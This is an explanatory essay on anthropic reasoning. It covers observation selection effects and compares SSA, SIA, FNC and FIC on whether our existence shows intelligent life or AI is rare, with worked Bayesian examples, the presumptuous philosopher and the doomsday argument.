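# Does anthropic reasoning show that intelligent life or AI is rare?

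## The question and the ideas it rests on

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation. (It is unrelated to the company Anthropic.) Cosmologists gave it its modern form in the 1970s, and philosophers and catastrophic-risk researchers have since applied it to life, intelligence and the human future. Humans know of only one planet with intelligent inhabitants, their own. The dispute is over what this single case shows about how often intelligence arises, how hard it is to build in a machine, and how long a civilisation is likely to last.

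Intelligence evolved on Earth through a process with no foresight, so it is natural to infer that it cannot be very hard to produce and that a good share of planets with life should have it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued similarly about artificial intelligence, saying that engineers can probably produce intelligence because blind evolution did.

But nobody could have observed that intelligence failed to evolve on their own planet. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. Every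 civilisation in either scenario will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether the true rate is one planet in ten or one in 10^1000.

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, defines an observation selection effect as a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. He introduces the idea with the example of a fishing net. Suppose you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is not evidence either way about whether the pond contains any. More data of the same sort would not help. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks every intelligent being in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes, but the survey would not show how many planets never produced intelligent life.

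### Why the observation carries no weight

Bayes' rule makes the objection exact. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability you give it before seeing the evidence. Each also has a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results add up to one, and you have the probability you should hold afterwards. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E, the rule takes this form:

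P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(E given A) / P(E given B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Evidence therefore shifts the balance between A and B only if it is more probable under one than under the other.

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter illustrated the rule with a barn before applying it to the universe. Something is eating the wheat in the barn, and the owner thinks mice and rats are equally likely culprits. A trap catches a mouse. If the trap could catch either animal, this would favour mice, because a mouse is the likely first catch if mice do most of the damage and an unlikely one if rats do. But if the only trap available is a mousetrap, too small for a rat, the first catch will be a mouse on either theory unless mice are very rare. Both likelihoods are then close to one, so their ratio is too, and the owner learns almost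 nothing about the culprit.

Hypothesis A is that life is common on habitable planets, and hypothesis B is that it is very rare. The evidence is that life exists on Earth. The first planet that any observers examine is bound to be their own, so this evidence has a likelihood of one under both hypotheses and, in Carter's words, "no discriminating power at all". Finding life on a planet around a nearby star that astronomers had picked at random would favour A, because their own existence did not require life there. Francis Crick, the molecular biologist, had described the faulty inference from life on Earth to life being common two years earlier and suggested calling it "the statistical fallacy".

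As Bostrom states, this reasoning holds only if intelligent life is likely to arise somewhere under both hypotheses. Suppose, for illustration, that a universe has 10^22 planets and that intelligent life arises on 1 in 10^1000. That universe would almost certainly contain no observers, so the existence of even one would count heavily against that rate. Hard Intelligence is tenable only if the universe is large enough to make intelligent life likely somewhere despite the low rate.

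Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White, reject the set-up. They think the fact to be explained is that intelligence evolved on Earth in particular, which is more probable if intelligence evolves easily. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong way to read the evidence. Much the same disagreement comes up below as a choice between two rules.

### Three claims under one name

People use "the anthropic argument" for at least three claims. The neutrality claim is that our existence is no evidence that intelligence is common. The rarity claim is much stronger, and says that the details of Earth's history show that intelligence is rare. The survival claim is that humanity's survival so far is no evidence of safety. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

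The neutrality claim is easy to mistake for evidence that intelligence is rare. Suppose that, before thinking about Earth, you give even odds to two hypotheses: intelligence arises on one living planet in ten, or on one in a million. (The universe is large enough for it to arise somewhere in either case.) If you treat Earth as a planet drawn at random, the likelihoods of finding intelligence on it are 0.1 and 0.000001, a ratio of 100,000 to 1, so you become about 99.999 per cent sure that intelligence is common. Once you allow for the selection effect, the ratio is 1 and your confidence returns to your prior of 50 per cent. If you had started at 90 per cent, you would return to 90 per cent. To go lower, you would need evidence that is more probable if intelligence is rare, and the selection effect is not such evidence.

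Much then depends on the prior, and nobody has a firm one. Carter observed that biologists could not predict from first principles how long intelligent observers should take to evolve, or even whether it should take much more or much less time than a planet has available. Someone who began with a confident view from chemistry or biology can keep it, but someone whose only view came from what Earth seemed to show has very little basis for one.

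Carter's 1983 paper also offered positive evidence for the rarity claim. He compared when intelligence appeared on Earth with the lifetime of the Sun, and concluded that civilisations like ours are probably "exceedingly rare". He could consistently hold both views because any observer is certain to find that observers exist, whereas the date they arrived could have been different and so can help distinguish between hypotheses. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) attributes to "many authors" only the weaker position that our existence should tell us very little about the abundance of life.

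The survival claim applies the mousetrap reasoning to danger. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, points out that every living human has an unbroken line of ancestors reaching back to the first microbes, through at least five major mass extinctions, although 99.9 per cent of all species have died out. He argues that it is a mistake to infer from this that our luck will hold, because anyone able to consider the question must have such a lineage. Sandberg and others use the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. Here too, the argument removes a reason for confidence, but showing that disaster is likely would require separate evidence.

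### Where the terms come from

The basic thought is old. Bostrom quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple looking at a picture of people who had made vows and escaped shipwreck. When asked whether he now acknowledges the power of the gods, the man asks where the painter put those who made vows and drowned.

The modern vocabulary began with Carter's 1974 paper, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*. Ellis (2011) records in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* that Carter had presented the paper at an astronomers' symposium the year before. Carter was reacting against what he saw as an exaggerated respect for Copernicus, who had taught astronomers not to assume that humans occupy the centre of the universe. In Carter's view, they had stretched this lesson into a dogma that our situation cannot be special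 in any way.

His leading example was the rough match between the age of the universe, in the natural units of physics, and a very large number that follows from the weakness of gravity. Paul Dirac had taken this coincidence as a sign that gravity weakens over time. Robert Dicke gave a simpler explanation in 1961. Observers like us need heavy elements from stars that have burned out and warmth from stars that are still burning, so they will find themselves in a universe about as old as the lifetime of a typical star. The coincidence therefore follows from ordinary physics and the existence of observers.

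Carter called the general lesson the anthropic principle and divided it in two. The weak version holds that our place and time in the universe must be compatible with our existence as observers. The strong version holds that the universe itself, including its fundamental constants, must allow observers to exist at some stage. By 1983 he was defending the strong version with less conviction, and his argument about evolution used only the weak one. He had also come to regret the word "anthropic" because it suggests that the principle applies only to humans, though any extraterrestrial civilisation could use it equally well. He thought "self-selection principle" might have been better.

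In the early 1980s Carter devised, but did not publish, the doomsday argument: the argument that, given our position in human history, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. According to *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the philosopher John Leslie first set it out in print in 1989 and treated it most fully in his 1996 book *The End of the World*. In this reasoning, a person is like a ball drawn from an urn. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, credits Bostrom with turning that idea into a formal rule in work published between 1999 and 2002. The main statement of the rule is *Anthropic Bias*.

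### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Bostrom's rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in a certain set, called your reference class. That class might be all humans, all intelligent beings, or all creatures with exactly your memories. The rule does not specify which.

In Bostrom's Dungeon, a thought experiment in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, the world consists of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and you cannot see the colour of your own. Most people would say that you should be 90 per cent confident that yours is blue. It seems sensible to reason as though you had been assigned to your cell at random, even though no physical process did this.

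The rival rule is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Dennis Dieks and Ken Olum, among others, developed it as a reply to the doomsday argument. Strictly, SIA is an addition to SSA, but "SIA" usually refers to the two together, as it does in Shulman and Bostrom's paper. They explain the difference between the rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss.

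In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, and numbers the rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this when you wake in one of the rooms. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

Start with SSA, and let the reference class be everyone God created. Before you see your room number, your situation is simply that of a person in a room. Everybody in the class is in that situation whichever way the coin fell, so heads stays at 1/2. Then you learn that your number is between 1 and 10. On heads, all ten people would learn this, so its likelihood is 1. On tails only ten in a thousand would, a likelihood of 1/100. Bayes' rule gives:

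P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent

SIA brings in an earlier step. You multiply the prior of each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you see the number, heads has a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 1,000 = 500. Tails is a hundred times as likely, and heads stands at 5/505, or 1/101. Your room number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, exactly as it did under SSA, and the two factors cancel:

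P(heads) = (1/101 × 1) / (1/101 × 1 + 100/101 × 1/100) = 1/2

Counting people gives the same answer more quickly. Ten people are in rooms 1 to 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the two outcomes are equally likely for someone in one of those rooms.

| Rule | Heads, before you see the room number | Heads, after you see it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone God created as the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
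| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The room number has the same weight as evidence under both rules, but under only one of them is waking up at all already evidence for the outcome with more people.

The SSA answer also depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, every member has made that discovery on either outcome, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If the class also includes a million people who live outside the rooms however the coin falls, 10 people out of 1,000,010 are in a room on heads and 1,000 out of 1,001,000 on tails. Knowing only that you are in a room, you would then favour tails by about a hundred to one under SSA. After you see that your number is in the first ten, the probability of heads returns almost exactly to 1/2, much as it does under SIA.

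SIA's results don't depend on the choice of reference class, as long as the class includes everyone in your situation. If a class has N members and n of them are in your situation, SIA multiplies the prior by N, and SSA's sampling step then multiplies it by n/N. N cancels, so the prior is multiplied by n regardless of the size of the class.

For intelligence, the gap between the two rules is enormous. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the neutrality claim follows because every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved in both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios. SIA weights each scenario by its number of observers like us, so someone who began with even odds would conclude, from their existence alone, that Non-hard Intelligence is 10^1000 times as probable as Hard Intelligence.

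## What our existence alone shows, under four rules of inference

Non-hard and Hard Intelligence are extreme cases, and Brewer and colleagues use a simple model to ask what existence shows about the rates in between. A universe contains N habitable sites, such as suitable planets. Life arises at a site with probability θ, and where there is life, conscious observers follow with probability φ. Each site therefore produces observers with probability p = θφ. In the model, N is known, p is unknown, and each successful site produces exactly one observer. (The results below would be the same if each produced a billion.) An observer named Alice wants to know what she can infer about p from her own existence. She has not looked at any other planet and does not know when life began on hers.

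Besides SSA and SIA, Alice could use one of two newer rules. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed that she update on the fact that someone with exactly her memories exists somewhere. His rule, FNC, is "non-indexical" because it ignores which observer she is. Neal also mentioned but did not adopt Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), which Brewer and colleagues have now developed in a preprint. Under FIC, Alice updates on the joint fact that someone with her memories exists and that she is the one selected from all observers.

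### The four likelihoods

Let ε be the tiny probability that any given observer has exactly Alice's memories.

Under SSA, with all observers as the reference class, a randomly chosen member of that class is certain to be an observer and has Alice's memories with probability ε. Neither probability depends on p, so her beliefs about p don't change.

Under SIA, she weights each value of p by the number of observers she would expect if it were true, which is Np, so a value twice as large gets twice the weight.

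Under FNC, she needs the probability that at least one site produces someone with her memories. A given site does so with probability pε, so all N sites fail with probability (1 − pε)^N, and the likelihood is:

1 − (1 − pε)^N ≈ Npε

The approximation holds as long as Npε is far below one, as it is in any universe too small to contain duplicates of Alice. Since ε is the same for every p, it cancels when she rescales, so FNC gives the same answer as SIA.

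FIC takes one more step. Suppose Alice knew the total number of observers, M. The probability that one of them has her memories is εM. Given that one does, the probability that a random selection from all M picks that one is 1/M. The product is ε whether M is one or a trillion. It is zero only if M is zero, because then there is nobody to select. Alice doesn't know M, so she averages over its possible values, and what remains is ε times the probability that M is at least one. Since all N sites fail to produce observers with probability (1 − p)^N, the FIC likelihood is:

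ε × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with N = 10^6, though they note that the true number of habitable planets could be much larger. Leaving out the constant ε, the rules compare as follows:

| p | SSA | SIA and FNC (Np) | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10^-7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10^-6 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10^-5 | 1 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 10^-3 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
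| 10^-1 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

FIC behaves like SIA and FNC when p is below about one in a million, and like SSA when p is higher. If p were far below 1/N, there would probably be no observers at all, so Alice's existence is evidence against such values. Once p is high enough that at least one observer almost certainly exists, her existence doesn't favor even higher values.

### How existence alone can yield 99.9 per cent

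To turn these likelihoods into conclusions, Alice needs a prior. Brewer and colleagues give θ and φ independent log-uniform priors, which spread probability equally over each factor of ten. The range from 10^-6 to 10^-5 gets as much as the range from 0.1 to 1. People often choose a prior like this when they have no idea of a quantity's scale. Its density is proportional to 1/θ for the first factor and 1/φ for the second, and the FNC likelihood is proportional to θφ. Multiplying them gives:

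[1 / (θφ)] × θφ = 1

The posterior for each factor is therefore uniform between its lower limit and 1, and 99.9 per cent of that interval is above 0.001. Alice becomes 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand habitable sites, and equally sure that more than one in a thousand sites with life produce observers. If the lower limit for each factor was 10^-20, she began only 15 per cent sure of each, because three of the twenty orders of magnitude lay above 0.001.

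N does not affect the result either. It multiplies the likelihood of every value of p by the same amount and cancels out on rescaling, so Alice would have reached the same confidence with a thousand sites as with 10^22. Brewer and colleagues add that she could have reached this confidence while locked in a cell all her life, and that her conclusion would make a large number of life-bearing planets in the Milky Way almost certain. They take this as a reason to reject FNC and regard it as a form of the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which someone settles a question of cosmology by counting the observers that each theory predicts.

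Comparison with FIC is simpler with one log-uniform prior on p itself, from 10^-20 to 1. Alice again starts with a 15 per cent probability that p exceeds 0.001. SIA or FNC raises this to 99.9 per cent. With a million sites, FIC raises it to about 48 per cent, because her existence removes most of the probability below one in a million and the rest is spread over roughly six factors of ten. With 10^22 sites, FIC leaves it at 15 per cent, since even the lowest p she considered would give about a hundred observers.

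These figures quantify Bostrom's proviso that the universe must be large enough to make observers likely even at the lower rate. If N is uncertain, FIC rules out only combinations of N and p for which Np is far below one.

SSA reaches the same answer as FIC in two stages. Brewer and colleagues point out that anyone who uses SSA takes the existence of observers as given, and so should already have allowed for it in the prior. With a million sites, that means lowering the prior probability of every p well below one in a million before applying SSA. Without this step, the prior just described would leave about 70 per cent of the probability on rates at which there would probably be no observers.

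### Very large and infinite universes

As N grows, the lowest rate compatible with observers existing falls in proportion. As N approaches infinity, the FIC likelihood becomes the same for every p above zero, so Alice learns only that observers are possible.

FNC also stops being informative, but only for a much larger universe. Its likelihood grows in proportion to Np only while a second person with Alice's memories is improbable. Neal calculates that if each of a brain's 10^11 neurons stored a single bit, there would be 2^(10^11) possible sets of memories, a number with about 30 billion digits. He estimates that, even on generous assumptions, the observable universe has room for only about 10^42 observers over its whole history. Duplicates therefore become likely only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. In a universe that large, someone with Alice's memories exists almost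 regardless of p, so the FNC likelihood levels off near one. Her existence is then no evidence about p, as under FIC.

FNC has a worse problem if the universe is infinite. Neal notes that theories in which the early universe expanded very rapidly usually imply an infinite universe. There, for every possible experimental result, somebody somewhere remembers seeing it, so we can't use FNC to learn even from ordinary scientific evidence. For now, Neal advises ignoring infinity. He doubts that the difference between a vast universe and an infinite one should decide questions about our own neighbourhood.

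Ćirković argued in 2001 that the difficulty extends to all such rules. SIA compares numbers of observers, which is impossible if every hypothesis predicts infinitely many. SSA and FIC have a similar problem, because nobody can draw at random from an infinite list with an equal chance for each entry. One way to avoid these problems is to compare the density of observers in a fixed volume, as Ćirković does in one version of the presumptuous philosopher. SIA then favours a high p again.

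### Neal's case for leaving selection out

Neal starts from a rule that most statisticians accept, which is to use all the evidence you have. Including an irrelevant fact does no harm. Your weather forecast would be the same whether or not you considered the name of your kindergarten teacher. Since it is hard to tell which facts matter in anthropic problems, he thinks it is safest to condition on every memory.

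He shows why this matters with an experiment that recruits between one and twenty people, each number being equally likely beforehand. Each subject goes to a separate room, tosses a coin three times and writes down the results. You get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, twenty subjects become about seven times as probable as one. That can't be right, because you had to record some sequence and it should not matter which. If you instead condition on everything you know, including that a subject with your hair colour, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding recorded it, the probability becomes proportional to the number of subjects, so twenty is twenty times as probable as one. Ordinary reasoning gives the same result, since you were twenty times as likely to be recruited by an experiment that needed twenty people.

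The example is persuasive, but it relies on a pool of people who exist whether or not the experiment recruits them. The abundance model has no such pool, because if p had been lower, fewer observers would have existed at all.

Another pair of procedures shows how FNC differs from FIC. Suppose a scientist runs a simulated universe in which beings may or may not arise. In the procedure that Brewer and colleagues describe as equivalent to FIC, the program selects one of the beings at random, if there are any, and prints its details. A printout describing Alice shows that the simulation was not empty, but is little evidence of how crowded it was. FNC treats Alice's knowledge of herself like the result of a second procedure, in which the scientist writes down Alice's details beforehand and has the program search for a match. A match would be strong evidence of a crowded universe, because it would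 be so unlikely in a sparse one.

Neither procedure created Alice, but Brewer and colleagues reply that nobody has to believe in a literal selection. A contestant facing three closed doors gives each a one-third chance of hiding the prize without supposing that anyone chose the door at random, and Alice can be equally ignorant about which observer's memories will turn out to be hers. Neal thinks the extra step of conditioning on being the selected observer amounts to saying that each observer has a unique "essence" beyond their memories, and that everyone knows their own. He sees no need for such essences. If they did exist, he adds, a larger population would presumably also give yours a better chance of existing, which would lead back to SIA.

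### The beings in the stars

Neal's most direct argument about p uses imaginary companions. Two people with the same evidence should agree if they both reason correctly, so a rule that makes them disagree is suspect.

In 1983 the astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only around stars within a narrow range of distances from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose that range covers 5 per cent of the galaxy, that a rival theory says such planets form everywhere, and that the two theories start at even odds. Suppose also that nobody has yet measured where the Sun is, and that a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The beings in our Sun discover that their star has a planet with people on it. This discovery is twenty times as likely under the rival theory, so they should favour that theory by 20 to 1.

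People who use SIA or FNC reach the same odds. People who use SSA with planet-dwellers as their reference class stay at even odds, although they can talk to the star-beings and have the same information. Putting both kinds of being in one reference class restores agreement, but in a strange way. The star-beings start out favouring Marochnik, since fewer planet-dwellers would make it less surprising to be a star-being. When they discover humans, they return to even odds, which the humans already hold.

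If each star instead contains trillions of these beings, humans and star-beings using the combined class agree on odds of 20 to 1 against Marochnik. Under SSA, the number of creatures living inside stars can therefore move the odds on a claim about how planets form from even to 20 to 1. Neal finds this implausible, since the number of star-beings seems to have nothing to do with planets. Under FNC, that number doesn't affect the odds.

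This is good evidence against SSA with a narrow class, but it supports only part of what FNC implies. The FNC likelihood is proportional to both N and p, so it favours a universe with more sites just as strongly as one with more productive sites. Companions can't provide an independent check on the preference for a larger N, because every observer who used FNC would share it, along with any sense that it was unreasonable. Neal accepts this and says that no clear conclusion follows about theories that differ in the size of the universe.

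Neal finds some consequences uncomfortable even for p. Suppose a calculation using Newton's theory of gravity puts the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy at a thousand, while a hasty one using Einstein's gives a billion. Suppose also that ordinary evidence, including the risk of a mistake in the second calculation, makes the two equally likely. FNC then favours the billion by a million to one before anyone has checked the working. Neal answers that many different factors could raise p, and that p can only go so high if civilisations interfere with one another. The pressure to increase p is then spread over all those factors, so it has little effect on any one of them. But this answer also relies on the evidence that we have met no other civilisations, so it cannot defend an inference from our existence alone.

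### Ćirković's objections to SIA

Five years before Neal's paper, Ćirković criticized SIA, mainly for being ad hoc, because he found no compelling reason to believe it apart from its use against the doomsday argument. Neal agrees that SIA is ad hoc and says the same of SSA. But the objection is much weaker against FNC, which yields the same likelihood from a general rule about evidence.

The other objections are to SIA's consequences. Applied without restraint, SIA would lead us to favor a theory with 10^99 observers in each planetary system over one with a billion, even though observers need energy to process information, which limits how many a region can support. A defender can reply that the first theory already has a negligible prior because of physics. In the abundance model the problem hardly arises, because p cannot exceed one.

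N has no such ceiling. Ćirković quotes Ken Olum's example of a crank who claims that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Under SIA, anyone who gives this claim a prior probability above one in 10^(10^100) must conclude that it is probably true. Nobody has ordinary evidence good enough to justify a prior that low. SIA favors an infinite universe even more strongly, by an unlimited factor over any finite one.

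None of this supports a low p. As Ćirković stresses, rejecting SIA only removes a bonus for hypotheses with more observers, without adding one for hypotheses with fewer.

### Who counts as a fellow observer

FIC needs a reference class just as SSA does, and neither rule specifies what belongs in it. Bostrom compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many statisticians are willing to leave to personal judgement. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, but choosing a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts. He argues that such a judgement should not change anyone's estimate of a physical fact.

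Brewer and colleagues think the problem comes from counting heads when one should be asking about proportions. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the size of any country. If the class is everyone in Wales and the United States, her FIC likelihood is the Welsh population divided by the total for both, which is simply the Welsh share. Starting from a uniform prior on that share, she raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. (She is mistaken, but most people in her position, reasoning the same way, would do better.)

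Now enlarge the class to the whole of the United Kingdom and North America. The denominator changes, and it looks as though the conclusion must change too. But the new likelihood is a product of two shares:

(Welsh share of the total) = (UK share of the total) × (Welsh share of the UK)

It is proportional to each factor separately, so Alice's birth is evidence for both a larger Welsh share of the UK and a larger UK share of the total. Widening the class has added a second question without changing the answer to the first. If her priors for the two shares are linked, she also has to account for that.

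The reply requires the reference class to be at least as large as the group the question is about. If Alice wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, a class containing only the Welsh is too small. If the class contains only Alice, the selection term disappears and FIC becomes FNC. Brewer and colleagues call their arguments on this point intuitive and leave the formal theory of reference classes to later work.

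For the abundance model, they use conscious observers as the class and expect that a different choice would be unlikely to change the result. But a wider class can change it. Suppose every planet with life has a thousand conscious animals, and those where intelligence evolves also have a thousand people. Compare φ = 1/10 with φ = 1/1,000, in a universe large enough to contain people either way. If the class is people, Alice's existence favours neither value. If it is all conscious creatures, people make up 1 in 11 of the class in the first case and 1 in 1,001 in the second, so the fact that she is a person favours the higher φ by 91 to 1. SIA would favour it by 100 to 1.

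The trillions of star-beings had the same effect. When the class contains a large population whose size does not depend on the rate in question, SSA and FIC give nearly the same answer as SIA. Brewer and colleagues' condition may even require the wider class here, because φ concerns all planets with life, including those where no intelligence evolved. They also say that a class could be made up of rocks, so consciousness is not a natural boundary.

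### The Noonday argument and solipsism

Lacki (2021) argues in *The Noonday Argument* that widening the class creates a problem of its own. He begins with a parable that parodies the simplest form of the doomsday argument, in which we are unlikely to live very near the beginning or end of human history. A teacher tells a student that we are equally unlikely to live very near the middle. About 109 billion people have been born so far, so the teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or countless trillions.

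The teacher's statistics are as sound as those behind the doomsday version. One could build a similar argument around any point in history, such as a third of the way through, so beginnings and ends aren't special. Lacki concludes that such arguments get their force from the factor of 1/N that SSA introduces, where N is now the number of people in the class. The more people there are, the less likely a random draw is to pick any particular one.

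He then applies the same factor to other minds. Suppose you give a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being. The probability that a random draw would be you is 1 if solipsism is true, but 1 in 10^11 if the other 10^11 or so people who have lived are real. Multiplying odds of 1 to 10^9 by 10^11 gives 100 to 1 in favour of solipsism, or about 99 per cent. If you count moments of experience rather than people, the factor is about three million times larger. Lacki considers this enough to make unrestricted SSA unacceptable. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that under FIC, too, solipsism makes the evidence most likely when the question is which beings are conscious, though they describe the evidence that humans are a large share of conscious beings as weak.

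Lacki also suggests a repair. "Only one person is conscious, and it is Alice" is one of about 10^11 such hypotheses, one for each person who might have been the real one. If solipsism's prior is divided equally among them, the version about Alice gets only about 10^-11 of it, which removes its advantage. The abundance result does not need this repair because no value of p singles Alice out, so the 1/M chance of selecting her is already balanced by the εM chance that someone like her exists.

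### What each side has to defend

The conclusion that our existence tells us little about p depends on three assumptions. The first is that we should treat ourselves as drawn from the observers who actually exist, so that the extra chances a higher p gives for someone like us to exist are not net evidence for it. Neal rejects this assumption. The second is that the reference class grows and shrinks with p. If it includes animals or other beings whatever p is, our existence can be strong evidence under FIC and SSA that intelligence is common. The third is that N is large, because in a universe with few sites our existence is evidence against low values of p under FIC too.

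Those who hold that our existence shows intelligence is common must defend the claim that when a theory makes it more likely that someone exactly like them exists, this counts fully in the theory's favor. The star-beings example is a good argument for this claim when theories differ only in p. But their likelihood is proportional to Np, so it also rises with N, and they have yet to explain why the same reasoning should not make them almost certain, without any observation, that the universe is enormous.

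## Thought experiments and bets that test the rules

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment about a philosopher who infers too much from his own existence. Bostrom and Ćirković give the full version in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. By 2100, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. T1 implies a finite universe with a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a finite universe with a trillion times as many. Theoretical considerations favour neither theory, but a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA says the experiment is unnecessary, because T2 is already about a trillion times as likely as T1. Bostrom and Ćirković consider this nearly enough to refute SIA.

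Their second version bears more directly on how common intelligence is. The universe is the same size under T3 and T4, but observers are a trillion times as dense under T4. Under both theories, the universe is large enough to contain a great many civilisations, but they are too sparse for us to expect to see another. In the abundance model, this means p is higher under T4. The philosopher is again sure of the crowded theory, T4, and bets ten thousand dollars against the physicists' one thousand that an experiment will confirm it. The result favours T3. Since such results are misleading only once in a million times, his odds for T4 fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he accepts the same bet on a repeat. If he lost again, he would still give T4 even odds.

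Joe Carlsmith (2021) defends the philosopher in *SIA > SSA, part 4*. He thinks it unfair to imagine the philosopher losing such a bet, because if SIA is right that would almost never happen. This reply assumes the rule in dispute, but it does show that the lost bets add little to the story, which is forceful because of the philosopher's confidence beforehand. Carlsmith also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gave SIA and SSA equal weight and averaged their answers would put T3 at about 25 per cent. Intuitions about p also conflict, since Neal's star-beings example was an argument for this kind of inference.

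The problem gets worse when a theory allows infinitely many observers. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, an essay in favour of SIA, describes rolling a 100-sided die. If it lands on any of 99 faces, one person is created, and if it lands on the last face, infinitely many are. Being the only person in the small world is 99 times as probable as being any particular person in the infinite one. But there are infinitely many people you could be in the infinite world, and any 99 of those possibilities are together as probable as the small world, so the probability of the small world drops to zero. The same happens for any nonzero prior on infinitely many observers. The essay adds that a real person should keep some doubt, because the theory itself might be mistaken.

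A user of SIA who has become certain that the universe is infinite can no longer compare the remaining theories by counting observers. Carlsmith admits this is a problem, but replies that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, also breaks down with infinite quantities and is still useful elsewhere. That is a fair reason to keep using SIA to compare finite populations, but it doesn't support the certainty that the universe is infinite.

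### The doomsday argument

SSA has its own unwelcome result, which *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* illustrates with numbers. The example assumes that humans are the only observers and uses Bostrom's figure of about 60 billion people born so far. (Other estimates run from about 50 billion to over 100 billion, but the difference doesn't matter here.) It compares two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be, 200 billion and 200 trillion. After considering risks such as asteroids and nuclear war, you give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent and the larger one 95 per cent.

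Now bring in your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. Under SSA, the probability of having any particular rank is one divided by the total. That makes your rank a thousand times as probable on the smaller total:

P(200 billion) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98

A 5 per cent chance that humanity will end fairly soon has become 98 per cent, without any new information about asteroids or wars.

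SIA cancels this result exactly. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the total number of people under that hypothesis, and updating on birth rank divides by the same total, which leaves the prior unchanged (Olum 2000, *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*).

| Probability that only 200 billion people will ever live | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary evidence about risks | 5% | 5% |
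| After allowing for your existence | 5% | 0.005% |
| After allowing for your birth rank | 98% | 5% |

The cancellation leaves any danger that you already believed in. (SIA also supports a separate argument that civilisations at our stage tend to die young, which depends on the empty sky.)

Even under SSA, the argument relies on the assumption that humans are alone. Suppose there are many civilisations, and you know that half of them end at 200 billion people and half at 200 trillion. Each contains exactly one person with your birth rank, so you are equally likely to be in either kind. But if you know only that all civilisations share the same fate, but not which one, the shift towards doom returns in full, because low birth ranks make up a larger share of the population when every civilisation ends early. Humanity's prospects then seem to depend on other civilisations, and Olum finds it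 very strange that places with no possible contact with us should affect our future.

If one hypothesis is that infinitely many humans will live, any particular birth rank has a likelihood of zero under it. Someone who uses SSA and knows their rank will then be certain that the total is finite. So SSA, like SIA, can make someone certain about whether the total is infinite.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently developed a version based on time. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of that life, and therefore that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. For a species about 200,000 years old, this gives a range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

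This version can be tested on things that have already ended. Olum tested it on Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. In one case early in a run, Gott's rule gave a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 days, but the records showed a 78 per cent chance. The rule did better with long-running shows because their lifetimes happened to roughly follow the pattern the rule assumes.

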